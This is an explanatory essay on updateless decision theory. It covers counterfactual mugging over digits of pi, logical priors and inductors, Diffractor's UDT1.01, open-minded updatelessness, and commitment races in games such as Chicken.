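The five-and-ten problem concerns the agent's own action. Logical counterfactuals also arise when Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, as Nesov proposed in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega says it has found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 on the same condition as for heads in the coin version.

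An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of ½, so a policy of paying is worth the usual $4,950. Unlike in the earlier case, though, the other outcome was never possible, because the digit could never have been odd. Nesov thought the agent should still pay, for the same reason as before.

Omega's side of the game is harder to specify. Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so it has to predict what the agent would have done if that digit were even. Suppose also that the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs the program, the program calculates 5 and pays, so Omega awards the agent $10,000 even though the agent's policy is never to pay when Omega actually asks for money.

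Nesov's Omega avoids this by editing the program. Wherever the program checks whether the digit is odd, Omega replaces the result with "no" and runs the rest. The edited program does not pay, so the agent gets nothing.

With a coin, Omega only needs to change an input. The same is true if Omega picks the digit's position at random, because it can then run the program with 10,000 in place of 10,001. With a fixed digit, Omega has to find the relevant calculation inside the program, where it may not be a separate step. Nesov thought the meaning of the problem would identify that calculation, since the agent and Omega both mean the same digit.

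One commenter asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit and considered what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, because Omega's result would depend on how it edits programs, and an agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite its own code to produce the result that wins the prize. Nesov replied that knowledge about small numbers affects far more of an agent's thinking, which makes that knowledge harder to edit but doesn't make the question meaningless.

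The problem is much clearer if Omega asks only what the agent would do after being told that the digit was even. Omega can then run the program with that message as its input. But a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that this works only if the agent doesn't calculate the digit for itself, since it would then discover that the message is false.

### Which part of the calculation to change

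Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness about logic, argued in a 2023 draft report that this makes the logical case different in kind from a coin flip. When the coin lands heads, Omega can show a simulated agent tails and see how it reacts. No reasoning by the agent could contradict what it sees, because a world in which the coin landed tails is logically consistent.

If Omega tells a simulated agent that an odd digit is even, the agent can calculate the digit, catch the lie, and perhaps conclude that it is in a simulation. In a world where the digit really was even, the agent's calculation would have agreed with Omega, so Omega has to falsify the calculation as well. Soto objects that there is no principled way to decide which part of the agent's thinking counts as calculating that digit.

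An example from the discussion of Nesov's post shows why the choice matters. What would 13 × 3 be if 3 × 3 were 8? Someone who multiplies one decimal digit at a time would get 38. A computer that multiplies in binary adds 13 and 26, without ever using 3 × 3, and would still get 39. The same difficulty arises when an agent calculates a digit of pi by two methods and compares the results. If Omega changes only one result, the agent notices the conflict. If Omega changes both, it also has to change any intermediate results the agent might check.

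One reply is that the agent encounters logical facts only through the experience of having calculated them, and calculations can go wrong. An agent that seems to have found an even digit can therefore suppose that it made a mistake and that the digit is odd, without having to imagine an impossible world.

The chance of an ordinary mistake is too small to justify paying, though. If the agent's calculations are right 99.9% of the time and it takes the result into account, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. To get an expected value of $4,950, it has to use the probability of ½ it had before calculating. That requires it to be updateless about the calculation, which the reply was supposed to explain.

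Dai had suggested a stronger version in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. If Omega predicts by editing the agent's program, an agent that finds an even digit can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent itself is the edited copy of one facing an odd digit. Both are equally likely by the agent's original probabilities, so paying is worth $4,950 however reliable its calculations normally are. But this assumes that Omega has already found the right part of the program to edit, so it doesn't answer Soto's objection.

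Imagining a faulty agent may also give the wrong answer about a working one. How someone would act during a sudden mental breakdown is poor evidence of how they would act with the same beliefs and a clear head. The reply's defender thought these were implementation problems, since some part of the calculation obviously determines whether the digit is even. That view is plausible for a short program with one procedure for calculating pi, but less obvious for a mind whose knowledge of arithmetic affects most of what it thinks.

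### How much the earlier self should know

Even if Omega's question is well defined, the agent has to decide how much mathematics to set aside. The same reasoning that favours a fixed prior about coins seems to favour a fixed "logical prior" about mathematics. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an agent with such a prior that bets on digits of pi would have to keep paying Omega even after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

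*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to construct such a prior. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The construction uses theories that label every mathematical statement true or false, including theories that contradict themselves. The quality of a theory is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, and the quality of a statement is the quality of the best theory containing it. A false statement about pi can therefore have a quality above zero.

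The attempt had trouble with counterfactual mugging, because Omega needs to know what the agent would do if the digit of pi were different. Any theory with the wrong digit must contain an inconsistency, and the definition gives no obvious reason why it should appear in the calculation of pi rather than in the description of how the agent responds to that calculation.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes another approach, in which the agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in. This could help with statements that the agent's axioms leave open, but not with the digits of pi, which the axioms already settle. The post concluded that the approach had confused uncertainty about theories with updatelessness about calculations.

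A logical inductor does not produce this updatelessness by itself. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that knows far more than the agent, except that only the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent whose inductor has learned that the bit is 0 sees no benefit in taking the $5, so it takes the $10. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent doesn't get the reward when the bit is 1.

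*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes running a logical inductor for a short time and using its probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the results of a longer run. In the pi problem, the early inductor assigns equal probability to the digit being odd or even, so the chosen policy is to pay, including when later calculation shows that the digit is even. The post reports that this solved several problems that seem to require updatelessness, but predicts that it won't provide the insight of a real solution. In particular, someone still has to decide how long the early inductor should run.

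*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) suggests that how long the earlier self may think should depend on the question. Few people would pay Omega over the third digit of pi, which they already know is the 4 in 3.14, but paying seems more reasonable for the trillionth digit.

Diffractor's rule lets the earlier self think for a time proportional to the length of the question. If it gets one second for each digit in the position number, it has about 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of pi and 15 for the quadrillionth. That isn't enough to calculate either, so the agent pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can answer almost as soon as it has understood the question, so it refuses.

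The rule makes the agent's choice depend on how Omega words the question. If Omega refers to the billionth digit as "the 1 + 1 + 1 + …th" and takes months to say it, the agent can use that time to calculate the digit and keep its money. Diffractor accepts this result, arguing that no agent can decide well without time to understand the problem.

A commenter on *UDT1.01* thought that what matters is whether Omega had already done the calculation and would really have paid, not how difficult the calculation is. Distrust may explain some of the reluctance to pay over the third digit, since it is hard to believe that Omega didn't already know that digit. But even an agent that fully trusts Omega has to decide which of its mathematical beliefs to set aside.

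### Observations that no plan covers

Thinking produces information, and a policy would have to cover that information too. Diffractor calls an observation, such as the result of a coin toss, plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to react to it. An unplanned observation is any other data that affects what the agent does, including the results of its own calculations.

A UDT1.1 policy lists a response to every observation the agent can plan for. To choose a policy, the agent has to estimate things like how likely each observation is and how a response in one situation affects the others. These estimates function as observations, because different estimates would lead to a different policy, but the policy has no instructions for responding to them.

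The agent could try to include the results of its calculations in its plan. The earlier problem had ten steps, two possible observations at each and 1,023 decision points. If each step also brings the yes-or-no result of one calculation, there are four possible combinations per step and 349,525 decision points. To fill in the larger table, the agent needs new estimates, such as how its response when it estimates that an action is helpful would affect the situation in which it estimates that the action is harmful. The table doesn't cover those new estimates, and planning for them requires a still larger table.

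Putting everything in the prior doesn't stop the regress. If the prior is rich enough to capture complicated patterns, the agent must do a lot of calculation to work out what the prior implies, and it again reacts to the results without having planned for them.

There is also a good reason to let calculations affect decisions. Suppose someone offers $1 for correctly guessing whether a distant digit of pi is even. An agent that must name its guess now expects 50 cents, while one that can calculate first gets the full dollar. In general, for an unknown fact x and an action y,

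max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)]

where f is the payoff and E is the average over x. The left side is the value of choosing before learning x, and the right side is the value of choosing afterwards. A policy can match the right side by listing a response to each value of x, as long as the policy doesn't affect how likely each value is. But the agent has to know f to write the list.

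Diffractor concludes that no agent can be completely updateless and proposes a more modest standard. An agent may use its unplanned observations however it likes, as long as it never does worse than it would by committing to a plan that ignores them. Such an agent has no reason to wish it were less able to think.

### What UDT1.01 optimises

UDT1.01 is Diffractor's attempt to meet that standard. Its agent receives a sequence of observations from its environment. After each history h, it also has beliefs it couldn't plan for, including estimates of expected utility, its own policy, and how its actions affect what happens elsewhere. Versions of the agent with different histories may disagree about these effects.

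The agent no longer chooses an action for each history in advance. Instead, it chooses an algorithm, or a random mixture of algorithms, to run on whatever beliefs it has when it gets there. Let π(h) be the mixture it would use after h, let A be any rival algorithm, and let ε be a small fraction. Diffractor's result is that

V[(1 − ε) π(h) + ε UDT1.01] ≥ V[(1 − ε) π(h) + ε A]

where V is the agent's expected utility. Whatever the agent was going to do, replacing a little of it with UDT1.01 is at least as good as replacing the same amount with anything else. Diffractor compares this to finding that the best small change to any meal is to add salt, in which case the best meal would be a block of salt.

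UDT1.01 itself also works through small changes. It estimates how expected utility would change if the agent became slightly more likely to take each action, then takes the action with the largest gain. Diffractor's Surprise Game shows how this can work. An agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights, so the expected utility is

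0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

Expected utility is highest, at 0.5625, when p is ¼. The agent fights when p is below ¼, because a slightly higher chance of fighting would help, and takes the safe reward when p is above ¼. If a logical inductor predicts the agent's behaviour, its estimate of p should settle near ¼, varying slightly above and below it. The agent then fights about a quarter of the time, without using a random number.

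Small changes don't always lead to the best policy. In the $10-or-$20 game, an agent that expects to say $10 after tails does better by saying $10 after heads too. Diffractor accepts this limitation but expects the method to do well when there are very many situations to adjust.

For each action, UDT1.01 adds up four terms, which use the beliefs of different selves:

- For effects on the agent's future, it uses the agent's current beliefs.
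- For effects on the past, such as whether a driver offered a lift, it uses the beliefs of the past self whose situation depended on the choice.
- For effects in other branches, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in.
- A correction allows for mistakes that an earlier self expected the later one to make, such as overlooking the value of an early commitment.

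In the pi problem, the latest self that didn't know the digit gave each possibility a probability of ½, so its beliefs favour paying. Those beliefs don't bind the agent absolutely, because the effects on its future can outweigh the other terms if they turn out to be much more important than the earlier self expected.

Diffractor describes the assumptions behind the result as "concerningly strong". The argument for the result assumes that the agent's present estimate of expected utility equals the average of the estimates it expects to make later. A related argument for delaying decisions assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than choosing it later. This second assumption fails against an opponent that can see present commitments but can't predict later choices.

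Diffractor planned ten posts for the sequence *UDT1.01* and promised the algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025, the sequence's page listed only the first five, which describe what the algorithm does but don't give it in full or prove the result. Diffractor wrote in the opening post that the attempt to formalise UDT "didn't quite succeed".

### Why a logical inductor doesn't fit

UDT1.01 needs a source for its beliefs, and Diffractor could not get it to work with a logical inductor. When a later self consults an earlier one, the earlier self must have an opinion on any question the later self might ask. The number of possible questions about how an action in some situation affects expected utility grows exponentially with the length of the history. On any given day, a standard inductor explicitly assigns probabilities to far fewer statements than that.

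The agent also can't simply get one more price from the inductor. Traders may base a bet on any other price, so the inductor has to work out all the prices together. It also has to check that no trader spends more than it has, which would mean adding up each trader's bets on every question anyone might ask.

The fifth post of *UDT1.01* offers a partial solution based on Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many floors. Statements of length n are on floor n. A trader starts on the ground floor with some money and bets on its way up. On each floor, it can see only the prices on that floor and the floors below, from that day or earlier. It may leave some money behind for the next day and carry the rest upstairs. Because of these limits, the price of any statement depends on a finite number of other prices, so the agent can later calculate what its earlier self would have believed.

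This solution can prevent traders from correcting the agent's estimates. Normally, if an agent's expected utility today is lower than the value it expects to estimate tomorrow, a trader could profit from the difference and push today's price up. But tomorrow's estimate may be a longer statement on a higher floor, which the trader isn't allowed to access. Diffractor's argument for UDT1.01 relies on bets of this kind, and its conflict with the restriction on traders remains unresolved.

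Prices can also be extreme when traders have staked very little money on them. The inductor could therefore lead the agent to believe that its choices in a great many situations strongly affect its earlier selves, and the agent could get stuck with terrible decisions made for the sake of those earlier selves. Diffractor thinks an auction might prevent this, because a trader would have to put down a substantial amount of money to make a situation count as important. Nobody has worked out how to build such an auction into the inductor.

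Finally, a trader that bets on very long statements waits so long to get its money back that on most days it has none left to correct bad prices. Diffractor is confident that, for any fixed multiple c, the inductor can eventually give sensible prices on day n to statements up to length c × n. The earlier self's beliefs about much longer statements will be worthless. The agent must therefore give its early selves little influence over situations in the distant future, and rely there on a later self that has had more time to think.

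## How can an updateless agent learn what it did not foresee?

A UDT agent can respond to what it observes, but it judges every response by the prior it started with. According to LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, this works well in well-defined problems that the prior considers likely, but UDT "in some senses, does not learn". If the prior is poor or leaves something out, the agent can never correct the mistake.

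### The same coin every week

Demski illustrated the danger in 2024 with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, and the agent pays. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 for each week in which Omega predicted that the agent would have paid after tails.

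A strict UDT agent never stops paying Omega, even though it knows from the first week that it will get nothing back. Skipping a week saves $100 if the coin landed tails and loses $10,000 if it landed heads, so by the prior, skipping costs $4,950 on average, however many weeks have passed. After 50 years, the agent has paid $260,000.

Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. They may feel this more strongly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

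Some commenters did not share this unease. One compared the problem to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The comparison seems right, because repetition multiplies the payment and the prize by the same number, so an agent that paid once has no new reason to stop. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already have the intuition.

An agent that multiplied the results in the two branches instead of averaging them would eventually stop. In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times.

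| Number of payments | Money after tails | Money after heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT recommends paying all five times, while the product is highest after two payments. But maximizing the product treats the two selves as negotiators who would each get nothing if they failed to agree. If they would each keep their $500 instead, the self that sees tails has no reason to agree to any payment. The same would happen in *Geometric UDT* if the bargain were between these two selves, because the fallback there is the updateful policy.

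### A prior broad enough to learn from

In Demski's second example, which doesn't depend on feelings about repetition, an agent's prior gives it an even chance of living on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards will reward it generously if its policy everywhere else is updateful. This can make the agent refuse to pay on Earth, even though it can see that there are no lizards there. The being that takes $10,000 from anyone who would have paid Omega can have the same effect.

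Demski argues that such worlds are hard to keep out of the prior. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which includes many strange worlds. People who say that UDT recommends paying Omega are assuming that none of these worlds changes the recommendation.

One commenter replied that worlds that reward a policy might be balanced by worlds that punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another commenter thought every Bayesian theory had this difficulty, and gave the example of an agent that avoids apples all its life because its prior favours a god who rewards this after death. Demski answered that UDT has that problem and also the one with the lizards, whereas an updating agent can forget the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth.

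Demski considered requiring the agent to catch up with its evidence eventually. Let Pₙ be the prior after updating on the first n observations. At time t, the agent follows UDT using P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. Suppose f(t) takes two years to reach the observation that Omega's coin landed tails. The agent pays 104 times before it stops. It loses $10,400 after tails and would have gained $1,040,000 after heads, so under the original prior, the policy's expected value is $514,800. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent can keep paying, because it has not yet caught up with the latest result.

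This agent is dynamically inconsistent, since its earlier self would have wanted to bind it to keep paying. Demski wanted to show that applications of UDT assume some learning that the theory may prevent. He did not claim that rationality requires agents to learn as this agent does.

Demski also argued that agents can be unsure which prior they should have. Suppose programmers know exactly what people value and can build a superintelligent machine that follows UDT. They have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and the machine will be able to work out which is correct. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous by the standards of the correct one, the programmers should want the machine to update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

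A strict updateless agent might answer that it has no choice but to trust its prior, which is the best description of the world it can give. But an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be. Philosophers express this kind of trust with the reflection principle:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = y) = y

If the agent learns that its later self will give X a probability of y, it adopts y now. The strict agent can accept this and say that its present prior already specifies how to use those later beliefs, so it needs no separate process for changing the prior. The present prior would then have to cover every set of beliefs the later self might have, and those sets may be as large as the prior or larger. Demski doubts that a finite agent could do this.

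He also questioned whether strict updatelessness is stable, because in 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would not want to rewrite themselves. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such theorems, but these rely on the original prior, so they don't help an agent that doubts it.

### Revising the prior

An agent may also discover a possibility it had never considered, like someone who learns of a crucial rule halfway through a board game. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), call such a discovery awareness growth and distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, then follows whichever policy still open to it is best by that prior.

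They illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Alice sees her opponent's move before she makes her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash.

A normal opponent predicts Alice's policy perfectly and makes the best response to it, so he dares if she would swerve on seeing him dare and swerves if she would dare. A "crazy" opponent dares whatever her policy is. Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy.

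| Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent might be crazy. She plans to dare and is certain that her opponent will swerve. Instead he dares, and she realises only then that he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and crashes.

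An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents before the game. If her answer is ½, daring is worth −5 under the revised prior and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. If her answer is 5%, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because once her opponent has dared, −1 is better than −10. The open-minded Alice changes her prior to include a new possibility, but she still doesn't update on her opponent's move.

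Alice also needs a way to choose the revised prior. Under a popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism, a new possibility leaves the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If she thought her opponent was three times as likely to be a person as a machine, and then gives 20% to something she had not thought of, she should now give 60% to a person and 20% to a machine. Critics point out that becoming aware of a possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. Their definition also allows an agent to change its principles for setting priors as it reflects, although they have not yet modelled this.

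### Does dynamic inconsistency return?

The open-minded Alice abandons the plan she made before the game, while the closed-minded Alice keeps to it. Macé and colleagues accept that closed-mindedness is dynamically consistent, but they think it is clearly undesirable when the prior leaves out something important. Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent without instructions, for example if a newly discovered rule forbids the move it had planned.

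*Open-minded updatelessness* defends changing the plan on the grounds that the old plan was best only among the possibilities Alice knew about. The discussion of the paper describes the open-minded agent as deferring to a version of itself that is aware of more. On this view, Alice's earlier self has no complaint, because she is doing what it would have planned if it had thought of everything she has thought of now.

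This works if the earlier self is willing to defer, but it may not be. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if revising the prior takes too much computing power, or if it might acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also treat it differently because it is open-minded.

Chicken is an example of this last problem. A normal opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can dare just to make her think of crazy opponents. If she then gives them a probability above 1/10, she swerves and gets −1. The same opponent would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice, and she would have got 0.

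Alice could avoid this by revising her plan only when doing so doesn't let others exploit her. In this game, she would then have to dare every time, and would crash whenever the opponent was crazy. With a revised prior of ½, that policy is worth −5, compared with −1 for the exploitable one. Macé and colleagues showed that no agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy by its revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

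One commenter thought Alice needed no special rule, because she could assign some probability from the start to her model being wrong, and commit to daring only if that was still the best policy. Macé and colleagues agreed that this would prevent some bad commitments, but said it didn't settle what Alice should do once she thinks of a specific possibility, such as a crazy opponent.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete. She can't give a probability to each missing possibility without knowing what it is, so the model instead gives her a subjective value for learning something unforeseeable. This gives her a reason to explore, but when she finds something, she still has to decide what to do about her earlier commitments.

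### Racing to commit

An agent could avoid most of these revisions by waiting to commit until it knew more. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explained why waiting might be too risky. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels without knowing what the other is doing, they crash.

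Committing first can mean committing at an earlier stage of reasoning, not necessarily at an earlier time. Drivers who deduce that their opponent will certainly dare are in the same position as drivers who see it happen, so they may want to commit before they think about the opponent too carefully. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he "couldn't actually commit to anything then".

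Agents can end up in conflict even if they commit only to resisting unfair demands. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One accepts Nash's rule of maximising the product of the gains, while the other accepts the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

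Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the first has no use for more than $50. Under Nash's rule, each gets $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each gets two-thirds of the most it could use, so the first gets $33.33 and the second gets $66.67. If the first insists on Nash's rule and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they demand a total of $116.67, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

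Soto argued in 2024 that the problem comes from a trade-off that no decision theory can avoid. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its situation, but other agents can then influence what it does by controlling what it learns. For example, a driver who swerves whenever an opponent dares him avoids crashes but encourages every opponent to dare him.

Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs and can commit to daring before they learn anything about each other. A driver who waits gives the other time to commit and then swerves, getting −1. A driver who commits gets 0, unless the other also commits without noticing the first driver's commitment, in which case both get −10. If the probability of that is r, committing has an expected payoff of −10r, so it is better than waiting when r is below 1/10.

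If each driver thinks r is 5%, each expects −0.5 from committing, so both commit and crash. A driver who thought r was 20% would have waited. Each choice is correct given that driver's prior, and neither driver can investigate the other before committing without risking the advantage. Soto concluded that no rule independent of the prior can determine which information an agent should act on.

Soto argued that if an agent learns everything and then decides what to use, the same problem arises in that decision. If the decision depends on all the information, others can still influence it. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen in advance to ignore some of what it learns, and may have chosen badly.

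Kokotajlo thought that open-mindedness did not end the race, because agents could still compete to influence what others become aware of. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent that had never considered such a threat, expecting it to revise its prior and give in. Macé and colleagues answered that the agent would have wanted to give in if it had considered the threat from the start. Kokotajlo replied that the same is true of ordinary victims, who may also want to give in even if they knew about the threat in advance. Open-mindedness therefore protects an agent from some of its own oversights but doesn't stop others from exploiting them.

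### Is updatelessness a fear of information?

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared to learn. He wrote that learning, for an updateless agent, means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the agent need not avoid any fact. He thought information could harm a rational agent only if someone perversely punished it for having learned something, and that anyone who did so would end up worse off.

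Soto agreed and admitted that the talk of fear was a caricature. A UDT agent can learn how its opponent drives and still dare, but it has to decide in advance whether its action will depend on that information. The trade-off concerns this decision. Agents with different priors will decide differently, so they may crash even though each has followed the best policy by its own prior. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent machines would have beliefs similar enough to prevent this.

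Greater intelligence may not help superintelligent machines much in reaching good agreements with each other. As a machine improves, beating a human at Go becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks reaching a good agreement is more like beating the copy, since each side also gets better at finding ways to take a larger share.

One commenter suggested that an updateless driver who meets an opponent committed to daring should sometimes dare too, to remove the incentive to bully. Suppose the fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each driver. If the victim dares with probability z, the bully expects −10z, which is worse than the fair arrangement if z is above 5%. With z at 6%, the bully expects −0.6. The victim expects −1.54, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving, but may seldom face this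 loss if the policy deters bullies.

Soto asked why the victim should still want to dare after learning that the opponent has already committed. A policy of daring anyway deters only opponents who predict it and respond to it, and opponents might instead commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from theirs. Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory.

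Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He suggests that an agent could put off thinking about what particular opponents might do until it has learned more about bargaining in general. It would then know more when it made its commitments, without first learning the facts that others could use against it. But someone has to judge in advance which topics are safe to learn about, and Soto's argument applies to that judgement too.

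### How much to forget

An agent can be partly updateless, as the series of rules between TDT and UDT illustrated. Another commenter on Soto's argument proposed updating on all calculations but on no observations. This would avoid penalising agents for thinking clearly, and the commenter was willing to give up the gains from paying Omega in bets on digits of pi. Soto doubted that the line between calculations and observations is sharp, and feared that an agent that followed this rule would lose out to others that didn't.

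Nesov framed the question as how much an agent should forget. Pure UDT gives the agent no choice about this, because the agent picks its policy from a position of maximal ignorance. But an agent that knows too little can't work out the best policy, or even write one down, and it may not have a clear idea of what it wants. A practical agent has to forget less than pure UDT requires, so it must decide how much to forget.

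In Nesov's view, an agent that forgets something becomes a different, more ignorant agent. It could instead keep its knowledge and choose a more ignorant agent whose decision it will follow. In counterfactual mugging, this might be a version of itself that knows about Omega's offer but not about the coin. Nesov says the chosen agent could also be a moral principle, or the knowledge that two agents have in common, if it can make decisions as an agent would.

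The agent must choose an adviser without looking at what that adviser would decide. Otherwise, an agent that had seen tails could compare several advisers and pick one who told it to keep the $100. Nesov thinks UDT may sometimes also forget too little. A suitable adviser might set aside the laws of physics, or even the agent's original preferences, as long as the agent would still think it a good idea to follow the adviser's policy.

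Nesov's proposal leaves open which adviser is best. An agent that already knows the coin landed tails may have a reason to choose an adviser who also knows it. To prevent this, the agent would have to decide how to choose an adviser before it sees the coin, when it may not yet know which facts it will need to forget.
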